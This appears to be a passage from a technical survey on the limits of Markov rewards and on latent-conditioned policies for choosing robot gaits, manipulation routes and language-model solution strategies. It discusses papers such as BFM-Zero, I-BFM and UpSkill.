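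In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the theorem as the claim that every environment has a set of policies that no reward can express. This misstates the theorem, because a reward can express every set of policies in a world with one state and two actions.

To find out how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that none exists. It solves a set of linear inequalities that compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action. They ran it on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. LTD3 looks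 for a set of very different good gaits, so there may well be no reward that makes exactly those gaits, and no mixtures of them, acceptable. However, the theory covers finite environments, and the walker's states are continuous.

### Memory removes most of the limit

The limping walker is a problem only because the reward has no record of the previous landing. If the state includes one extra bit for whether the knee was stiff or bent at the last landing, the designer can subtract a point whenever the two knees differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general form of this remedy, the reward machine, which stores just enough about past events to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so that standard algorithms work again.

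In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent preferences between possible histories. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it brings. In general, calculating that reward requires remembering the entire past. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, under which an earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse their order. The preferences of the user who dislikes limping violate this axiom, because a stiff right landing is better than a bent one after a stiff left landing but worse after a bent left landing.

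A reward can also have several components. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), such a reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Two components are enough for the walker. One counts landings on a stiff left leg or a bent right leg, and the other counts landings on a bent left leg or a stiff right leg. Each limp scores 2 per stride on one of these counts, while the acceptable gaits score 1 on both, so a limit of 1 per stride on each count excludes only the limps.

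Requirements about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state, are harder to express as rewards. A robot could make the same movements whether or not it meets this requirement. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward typically can't express such tasks, although they use their stricter test, under which the reward has to rank every policy.

This limit matters when a user accepts several different gaits but not their mixtures. It doesn't explain why a hopper's gait would be hard to request when the user wants only one kind, such as one with the lower knee bent and the upper knee straight, since both angles are part of the state.

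### Designers do obtain named gaits

Hand-written rewards can produce a chosen gait on a real robot. In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) trained the two-legged robot Cassie to stand, walk, run, hop, gallop and skip. They say that a plain reward for moving forward leaves too much open and leads to "massive variance in policy behavior". Their reward instead divides each stride into phases, penalising force on a foot when it should be swinging and speed when it should be standing. One number sets how much of the stride each foot spends in the air, and another sets the delay between the feet. A delay of zero gives a hop, half a stride gives a walk or a run, and values in between give a gallop. Skipping needs four phases instead of two.

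This reward depends on the time within the stride, so the policy receives two clock signals as extra inputs. They serve the same purpose as the extra bit for the limping walker.

The basic idea can be stated in two sentences, but Siekmann and colleagues' full reward also includes penalties for errors in speed and direction, abrupt changes of action, torque and shaking of the pelvis. When they trained one policy on several gaits, it sometimes walked asymmetrically when it should have hopped, so they added one penalty that applies only to hopping and another only to standing. Each policy took 24 to 36 hours to train.

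Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, extended the approach to a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Their policy receives a gait label, which works like a categorical latent input whose meanings the designers have fixed in advance. The label also switches reward terms on and off, so that a term for pushing off the ground applies in running but not in standing. They list ten such terms:

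| Gait | Terms that apply to it |
|---|---|
| Walking | Foot-contact pattern, foot clearance, straight knee |
| Running | Foot-contact pattern, push-off, short ground contact |
| Standing | Contact with both feet, stable body |
| Changing gait | Foot-contact pattern, smooth deceleration |

These are in addition to shared terms for speed, torque and body height, a term that makes the arms counterbalance the legs, and others that the paper omits for brevity. Peng and colleagues also had to train the behaviours in sequence. The robot first learned to walk at up to 2 metres per second, then to stand and to stop, and only then to run. They report that training all the gaits at once often leads to conflicting rewards and unstable exploration.

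In simulation, the policy stood, walked, ran and changed smoothly between gaits as the commanded speed rose to 3 metres per second and fell again. Tests on the real robot showed standing, walking and stopping, but not running. The ten reward terms were not removed one at a time, so some may be unnecessary.

The straight-knee term is the most direct evidence against the remark, because it rewards the kind of posture that distinguishes the hopper's gaits. The comparison is loose in another respect, because Peng and colleagues' system chooses the label from the commanded speed and the robot's motion. The user therefore gets a suitable gait for each speed rather than a choice of gaits at one speed. Cassie's hop, gallop and walk are closer to what LTD3 offers.

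More recent work suggests that designing rewards by hand is still laborious. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *GaitSpan* that reward terms which steady a walk may suppress running, and that rewards for dynamic movement are hard to balance as speed increases. Their method uses no gait labels. It starts from a policy that can already walk, replays that policy's rhythm at different rates, and adds a reward based on a leg that compresses and rebounds like a spring. The robot rarely left the ground when trained with the rhythms alone. With only the spring reward, it left the ground at high speed but followed commands poorly beyond the range it had trained on.

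Osa and colleagues' remark therefore holds if "challenging" means laborious, but not if it means out of reach.

### Where the designer's choices remain

LTD3 removes the gait-specific terms but still depends on a hand-written reward. The speed cap determines how many gaits can earn equal reward, and the rule for ending an episode determines which gaits are possible. The walker's episode ends when its torso drops too low, so it gets no further survival bonuses and can't learn to crawl at any value of z.

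The effort penalty matters more for some bodies than for others. Its weight is 0.001 for the walker but 0.1 for the ant. When all motors run at full strength, the ant, which has eight, loses 0.8 of a possible 2 points per step, while the walker loses 0.006 of a possible 3. The ant's reward therefore favours gentle gaits, while the walker's is nearly the same for gentle and vigorous ones. The original half-cheetah task also has a weight of 0.1. Osa and colleagues dropped the penalty, which kept vigorous gaits competitive, because an agent running all six motors at full strength would otherwise have lost 0.6 points per step when the speed reward was capped at 1.

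Even a method with no task reward involves such decisions. In MOD-Skill, Cui and colleagues reward recognisable skills but subtract penalties for vertical speed, rolling and pitching, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, and collisions. The penalty for vertical speed discourages bouncing. It is twice the square of the speed, so a bounding gait whose vertical speed swings between −1 and 1 metre per second loses an average of 1 point per time step, more than a fifth of the largest possible skill reward.

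Cui and colleagues also divided the robot's readings among the three posterior models by hand. They aim to rely less on expert knowledge in future work.

### What choosing afterwards can replace

Choosing a value of z can replace a reward term that breaks ties between behaviours. A user who prefers the walk to the hop can watch both gaits and pick one, instead of thinking of a contact bonus, setting its size and discovering that it also rewards shuffling. This is most useful when users can easily recognise what they want but would find it hard to put into a formula, such as a gait that looks relaxed.

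The user's choice also isn't subject to the Markov limit, because a person who watches a whole episode can reject a limp even if no reward expresses the objection. But the user can only choose a gait without a limp if training produces one, and maximizing mutual information doesn't favour such gaits. Suppose z has two values and the simplified walker has learned the two symmetric gaits. One landing reveals which gait is running, so the mutual information between z and the state-action pair is log 2. If the walker has learned the two limps instead, the landing foot and its knee together still reveal z, so the mutual information is the same. Using four values of z, one for each gait, doesn't raise it either, because each landing then fits two of the four gaits. Training might therefore give the user two good gaits or two limps.

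A more serious problem arises when the task reward omits a requirement that every learned gait violates. The walker's reward, for example, has no term for how hard the feet strike the ground, unlike the ant's and the humanoid's. Suppose a real walker's feet can withstand only gentle landings, and landing gently slows it from 2 to 1.9 metres per second. The gentle gait then earns 100 fewer points over an episode, so the updates for return push the gait at every value of z towards hard landings. The information updates don't counteract this, because they reward differences between gaits, not gentleness. A tolerance like SMERL's 10 percent permits the gentle gait but doesn't favour it over harder ones.

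Trying more settings helps only if some of them produce an acceptable gait. If none do, the user can pick the least harmful gait, but getting an acceptable one takes a new reward term and more training. The user also has to notice the problem, and a hard landing may look normal on video.

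## Extension to humanoid robots, manipulation and language models

A behavioural foundation model is a latent-conditioned policy that learns many behaviours before anyone gives it a task. The user then computes z from a reward, a pose or a recorded motion, so the model can often meet a new requirement without the retraining that LTD3 would need. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints.

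### A latent input that stands for a reward

In BFM-Zero, z consists of 256 numbers. The method turns each state s into 256 features, φ(s), and each z stands for a reward:

r(s) = φ(s)·z,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If one feature were large whenever the robot's arms are up, a z with a large positive number in that place would reward raised arms, and a large negative number would reward lowered ones. The training program draws many values of z, and for each one the policy learns to earn the highest discounted sum of the matching reward.

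This differs from mutual-information training because no posterior model predicts z and the robot gets no reward for making its behaviours distinguishable. Two values of z lead to different behaviour only if their rewards require it. The formula resembles METRA's reward but depends on the state itself instead of the change in state, so the robot can keep earning reward by continuing a regular gait.

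The features come from the forward-backward method, which trains two networks, F(s,a,z) and B(s′), that each output 256 numbers. Training fits them so that

expected time in s′ ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′).

The left side is the discounted time the policy will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then continues with the same z. On the right, ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. F describes which states the policy will go on to visit, and B describes s′ as a state to be reached. The training program checks predictions one step apart, because the expected time in s′ from now on has to equal the time spent in s′ at the next step plus γ times the expected time from there.

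The return for any reward r is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. Substituting the approximation gives

Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of B(s′) × r(s′) over the training data.

The average z_r doesn't depend on the policy, so a user can calculate it directly from r. Given z_r as input, the policy chooses actions that make F(s,a,z_r)·z_r large, which is the estimated return for r.

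| What the user supplies | How the program computes z |
|---|---|
| A reward, r | Averages B(s) × r(s) over 400,000 stored states |
| A pose | Applies B to the pose |
| A motion | Adds up B over the next few frames, and repeats this at every step |

With a motion, z therefore changes 50 times a second.

A simplified example, in which B and z are single numbers, shows how this calculation can lose information about a user's request. Suppose the robot's arms are up in half the stored states, where B = 1, and down in the other half, where B = −1. A reward of 1 for raised arms gives z = ½ × (1 × 1 + (−1) × 0) = 0.5, so the policy prefers raised arms. If the user instead rewards having the left foot in front, which is equally common with the arms up or down, the positive and negative terms cancel, so z is 0 and carries no information about the request.

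The full model has 256 features, but the same limit applies. The features are φ(s) = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B(s), where E averages over the training data. This makes φ(s)·z_r the least-squares fit to the requested reward, so any part of the reward that the features can't express is lost before the policy acts.

### How recordings keep the movement human-like

A robot could earn many of these rewards by flailing. BFM-Zero therefore adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the robot's movement from 2.4 hours of human motion capture adapted to the robot's body. The robot earns a reward for movements that the discriminator classifies as recordings. The discriminator also receives z, which for a recorded clip is the average of B over the clip's frames. This encourages the policy to move like a clip when it receives that clip's z.

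A further set of penalties discourages joint angles near their limits, jerky actions, slipping feet and contact between body parts. The policy is trained to maximise

F(s,a,z)·z + 0.05 × Q_human + 0.02 × Q_penalty,

where the last two terms estimate future reward from the discriminator and from the penalties. In simulation, results were much the same with or without the penalties. On the real robot, removing them made it highly unstable.

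### Control of the real G1

Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards in simulation, including walking in a given direction, crouching and raising the arms. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, so the maximum over 500 steps is 500. The model averaged 221.9, while a version with complete information about the robot's state and no random variation in its physics averaged 299.3. A user can state a goal as a formula, but the robot may achieve it only partly.

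BFM-Zero estimates z from a sample of stored states, so each repeat of the calculation gives a slightly different z. With the reward for standing still, a few repeats led to very poor performance. With a reward that specifies wrist heights, the repeats produced several different ways of raising the arms on the real robot. These variants are the closest BFM-Zero comes to LTD3's choice of gaits, since they all serve one reward. But they differ because of which states happened to be sampled, and Li and colleagues show them in pictures without reporting each one's return.

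A user can combine requests by adding their rewards. Because z_r is an average of B × r, the z for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their z values. Adding a reward for raised arms to one for walking backwards made the robot do both.

The same arithmetic explains the interpolation test. The z values lie on a sphere, and Li and colleagues took the point halfway along the arc between two of them. Because the two vectors have the same magnitude, this midpoint is their sum, rescaled. The halfway setting therefore weights both rewards equally. In pictures from simulation and the real G1, it produced recognisable movements between the two originals.

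A policy that maximises the sum of two rewards may choose one behaviour instead of blending both. If one reward gives 1 point for sitting and the other gives 1 point for standing, their sum gives 1 point for either and nothing for a half-crouch, so the best policy sits or stands. Behaviour could therefore change abruptly at some point along the arc. Li and colleagues don't report a score for intermediate settings, so we can't tell from their test how often this happens.

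Li and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed six recorded motions. Their error measure, the square root of the sum of the squared errors of 29 joints, averaged 1.14 radians on the real robot and 0.80 in simulation. If the errors are similar in size across joints, that is about 12 and 9 degrees per joint. They report a gap of only 0.0117 radians (0.7 degrees) per joint, apparently because they divided the difference by 29. For errors of similar size, the correct divisor is the square root of 29, which gives a gap of about 3.6 degrees.

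### Searching for a better setting

When the computed z works badly, a program can search nearby values for a better one. Li and colleagues fixed a 4 kg weight to the G1's torso and tried to make the robot stand on one leg. With the z computed from the pose, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds.

They then used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of z values in a simulator, keeps the best, and draws the next batch around them. The score counted the time the right foot was more than 15 centimetres off the ground without unintended contact, minus the usual penalties. With the z this search found, the robot balanced for over 15 seconds without any change to the network's weights.

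This search uses more than the 25 trials in the LTD3 test. In a separate simulated experiment, Li and colleagues ran 20 rounds of 1,024 candidates, or 20,480 trials for one search, which is too many for a person to watch on a real robot. The balance result is also a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a search succeeds.

### Dependence on the training motions

The first limitation Li and colleagues list is that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the training motions. They tested this by training on the original recordings, on 6.5 hours from another collection, or on mixtures of the two. Performance on reward-based tasks fell when they left out the original recordings, which matched most of the test tasks more closely. With only the original recordings, larger networks soon stopped improving at following unfamiliar motions. These comparisons used one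 training run per setting.

The robot can produce movements that aren't in the recordings. When Li and colleagues ran 1,000 random values of z, most of the resulting movements were far from the nearest recorded clip. The most common distance was about 1.5 on their measure, compared with 0.6 when the robot was set to follow a clip. Nobody scored these random movements on a task, so they may not be useful.

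The other two limitations they report concern adaptation. They expect more complex movements to need a controller that adjusts better to the real robot's physics, and they call their tests of searching and fine-tuning preliminary.

### Handling objects

BFM-Zero's state describes only the robot's body, so a user can't write a reward that depends on a box. In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added the box's position, its velocity and its contact with the hands to the state. They trained one policy on recordings of both locomotion and box handling, then compared it in simulation with OmniContact, a method that plans the movement and replans after a failure. A trial succeeded if the box ended within 20 centimetres of its target.

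| Task | I-BFM | I-BFM, after a forced fall | OmniContact | OmniContact, after a forced fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 94.3% | 89.3% | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| Push | 75.0% | 74.3% | 42.0% | 2.7% |
| Kick | 70.0% | 60.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The two methods carry the box almost equally well until the robot falls. With I-BFM, the robot can then get up and continue, because its z specifies what should happen to the box without requiring the robot to follow a planned path. The average final error for carrying is 0.15 metres in the table of results but 0.11 metres in the text.

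To make a robot carry a box, Han and colleagues wrote separate rewards for phases such as lifting, transporting and lowering, and computed a z for each. A program then switches between these values according to the box's distance, its contact with the hands and the progress of the task. This avoids retraining, but someone still has to design the rewards and the switching rules.

The form of the command also matters. In an earlier version, z averaged the features of the next eight frames, which could hide what the robot should do first. Han and colleagues replaced this average with a direction from the robot's current state towards a target, and trained the policy with both the next frame and the eighth frame as targets. The success rate for carrying rose from 51.0 to 94.3 percent, while the error in following joint angles hardly changed.

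On a real G1, the policy carried, pushed and kicked a 0.7 kg box in a room with motion-capture cameras, and it recovered after people moved the box or disturbed the robot. Han and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minor, but give no success rates for these tests. In one demonstration, they used z to affect both the goal and the style of movement by blending the z for approaching a box with the z for boxing, and the robot threw punches as it approached the box.

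### Interpolating between imitated movements

A humanoid's latent input can represent a movement command instead of a reward. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to imitate the actions of a controller that already followed recordings of human movement. During training they hid random parts of the command, such as the path of the torso or the target positions of the limbs. One part of the network turns the remaining command into z at each step, and another turns z and the robot's sensor readings into actions.

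Zeng and colleagues tested interpolation with a roundhouse kick. The robot turned without raising its leg when given only the torso command, and raised its leg without turning when given only the limb command. Halfway between the two z values, it completed the kick. They saw a clear transition as they moved z from one end to the other.

They also tested values of z beyond the ends of the range. They moved z further in the direction from no command to the full command, by a factor λ, and measured how far points on the body were from their targets on motions outside the training set.

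| λ | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1 mm |
| 0.5 | 59.0 mm |
| 1.0 | 58.7 mm |
| 1.5 | 60.5 mm |
| 2.0 | 67.7 mm |

A moderate push improved tracking slightly, and a large one made it worse. No comparable measured latent sweep is available for LTD3's gaits, although this one measures accuracy, not the style of movement.

### Choosing a route for a robot arm

A robot arm can often reach a drawer handle from either side of an obstacle, and a diffusion policy can learn both routes from demonstrations. The policy turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, step by step, so the noise largely determines which route the arm takes. *From Noise to Control* adds a continuous latent variable z to make that choice explicit.

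An encoder network compresses each demonstrated path into a z, and part of its training is to reduce the penalty

(‖z_i − z_j‖ − κ × d_ij)²,

where d_ij measures how much paths i and j differ after allowing for differences in speed, and κ is a fixed scale. If one pair of paths differs twice as much as another, its z values should be twice as far apart. Nearby settings therefore correspond to similar paths by design. In LTD3, any such order is a by-product of training.

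The experiments blocked either all of the demonstrated routes or all but one. Each time, the robot received one new demonstration that worked, and a program searched for the latent value z that best reproduced it, without changing the policy's weights. The method succeeded 95.0 percent of the time across 24 blocked scenes in eight simulated tasks, compared with 43.1 percent for the best of eight other methods. On a real arm, it opened a drawer in all five trials in each of four scenes, while an ordinary diffusion policy succeeded in five, three, one and two trials.

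These tests show that z can express a solution somebody has already demonstrated. They don't show whether a user could find that solution by adjusting z, which would be a harder test.

Changing one part of the method at a time shows which parts matter when every demonstrated solution is blocked.

| Version | Closing a drawer | Picking up a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 82.5% |
| Without the distance penalty | 11.7% | 62.5% |
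| With a categorical z | 0% | 0% |
| With z only appended to the input | 82.5% | 25.0% |

The categorical version fails because it has no settings between the demonstrated ones. The last row concerns networks that ignore z. In the full method, z rescales and shifts the signals in many of the network's layers, which makes z harder to ignore than if it were just a few extra inputs.

When the researchers moved z between groups of demonstrations, the arm's path around the obstacle changed gradually, including on the real robot. In the cup task, the gripper's grasp point also moved gradually around the rim. But that task accepts only four grasp points, 90 degrees apart, and a grasp halfway between two of them counts as a failure. Intermediate values of z can therefore fail at the task, and the researchers report no success rates for them.

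### Keeping several solutions during fine-tuning

Diffusion policies can learn several solutions to a task, but reinforcement learning, which is often used to improve them, tends to concentrate on whichever solution earns the most reward, so the others can be lost. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* uses mutual information to counter this.

The method freezes the original policy's weights and trains a second, "steering" policy. This policy receives the state and a categorical z, and chooses the noise for the original policy. Its reward is the task reward plus a weighted diversity term, DIAYN's intrinsic reward. Training starts with the diversity term alone, so that each solution has its own value of z before the task reward can push the policy towards one of them.

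As in DIAYN, the posterior model receives only states, to avoid rewarding an arm for moving its spare joints differently while its hand follows the same path.

The next table compares steering in simulation with and without the diversity term. A solution counts as kept if the robot succeeds at it at least 80 percent of the time. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Known solutions | Kept without the term | Kept with the term | Overall success without and with the term |
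|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 78%, 88% |
| Moving past obstacles | 24 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100%, 100% |
| Four-legged walking to goals | 4 | 1.0 | 3.67 | 100%, 97% |
| Kitchen tasks in any order | 24 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 99%, 82% |

The diversity term helped on all four tasks but did not preserve every behaviour. The obstacle policy could use 20 of the 24 routes before fine-tuning and lost half of them. In the kitchen, z had 64 values, but the robot could reliably complete the tasks in only two or three orders, so a user who tried every value would find many duplicates or failures.

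Mutual information wasn't always necessary either. Another form of fine-tuning, which adds small corrections to the original policy's actions, also kept an average of 3.67 of the four walking solutions without it. Small corrections mostly preserve the original behaviour, so they are less likely to destroy its variety.

### Varied attempts from a language model

*UpSkill* applies the mutual-information objective to language models that solve problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can make a model's repeated attempts more alike. This wastes attempts when only one has to be correct, as when writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The usual measure then is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

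Strategies with different strengths can raise pass@k without raising average accuracy. If two independent attempts at a problem each have a 50 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. If one attempt has a 90 percent chance and the other has 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but at least one succeeds 91 percent of the time.

Here z is a strategy number, which the training program writes at the start of the prompt. The reward for an answer is

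correctness − β × (drift from the original model) + α × Σ log [ p(y_t|x,z,y_<t) / p̄(y_t|x,y_<t) ].

Here, x is the question, y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of one), and y_<t is the answer so far. The denominator, p̄, is the token's average probability over all strategy numbers. An answer therefore scores highly if it is much more likely under its own strategy number than under the others. A language model calculates these probabilities anyway, so the method needs no posterior model.

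The researchers describe the average of this sum as an estimate of the mutual information between z and the whole answer. That is correct for a one-token answer but not in general. After the first token, the correct average would give more weight to the strategies that fit the earlier tokens, whereas p̄ weights all strategies equally. With five strategies, the mutual information can't exceed log 5 = 1.61 nats, but a 100-token answer scores 161 if only the chosen strategy would produce each token. The reward thus encourages the model to keep signalling its strategy throughout the answer, which it could do through differences in wording alone.

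The first test used a small model that received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third.

| Training | Success with one attempt | Success with five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Correctness and mutual information | 39.0% | 89.7% |

All five attempts were effectively the same without the mutual-information reward, but adding it made different strategy numbers favour different arithmetic operations, so a user could work out roughly what each number does. The higher score is weaker evidence that the strategies complement one another, because at least one of five independent attempts with a 39 percent chance each would succeed 91.6 percent of the time if all the problems were equally hard.

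The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers trained three small open models with five strategies on 2,000 problems and tested them on 500 others. The table gives each model's change in pass@5 after this training, in percentage points.

| Model | Correctness only | Correctness and mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
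| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

On 500 problems, adding mutual information led Qwen to solve 16 more and Llama four more, though four is too few to rule out chance. The researchers also tried several settings for each model and left out training runs that had failed by their criteria, which makes the method look more dependable than it would be for a new user. They suggest that the third model did worse because it is smaller and had already been trained more heavily.

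Accuracy on a single attempt fell with the digits but not with Qwen and Llama. A model can word its reasoning differently and still reach the same answer, while changing one symbol in a short sum usually makes it wrong. This also limits the benefit, since five wordings of the same method will tend to fail on the same problems. The gains did not carry over to HumanEval, a programming test, where the Llama model trained with mutual information did substantially worse than the original. Using more than five strategies on GSM8K did not help.

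For word problems, z gives a user varied attempts more than interpretable control. The program runs several strategy numbers and collects the answers, so nobody has to know what any number means. The objective measures mutual information separately for each question, so strategy 3 would score the same whether it always used algebra or switched to trial and error on some problems. A shared network may produce some consistency across questions, but the reward doesn't require it. *UpSkill* states that interpretable strategies are not its main focus.

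### Choosing a method and choosing a goal

LTD3 and *UpSkill* each use one definition of success for every value of z. A user can make the walker hop, but no value of z selects a policy trained to put a gentle landing ahead of speed. The language model's five strategies all earn their correctness reward for the right answer. A user who prefers a careful explanation to a quick one can pick the best of the five, but none of them was trained to be careful.

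In BFM-Zero, the latent variable z changes the goal the policy pursues, so the user again faces the difficulties of writing rewards. For example, a bonus for foot contact can make the robot shuffle. But the user sees the shuffle within seconds and can try another reward formula without retraining the policy.

Even then, z doesn't fully determine the goal. The policy is also trained to move like the recordings and avoid penalties, and it receives only the part of the request that its features can express. A user can check the result by watching the robot in the situations that matter, but the formula doesn't guarantee what the robot will do in others.
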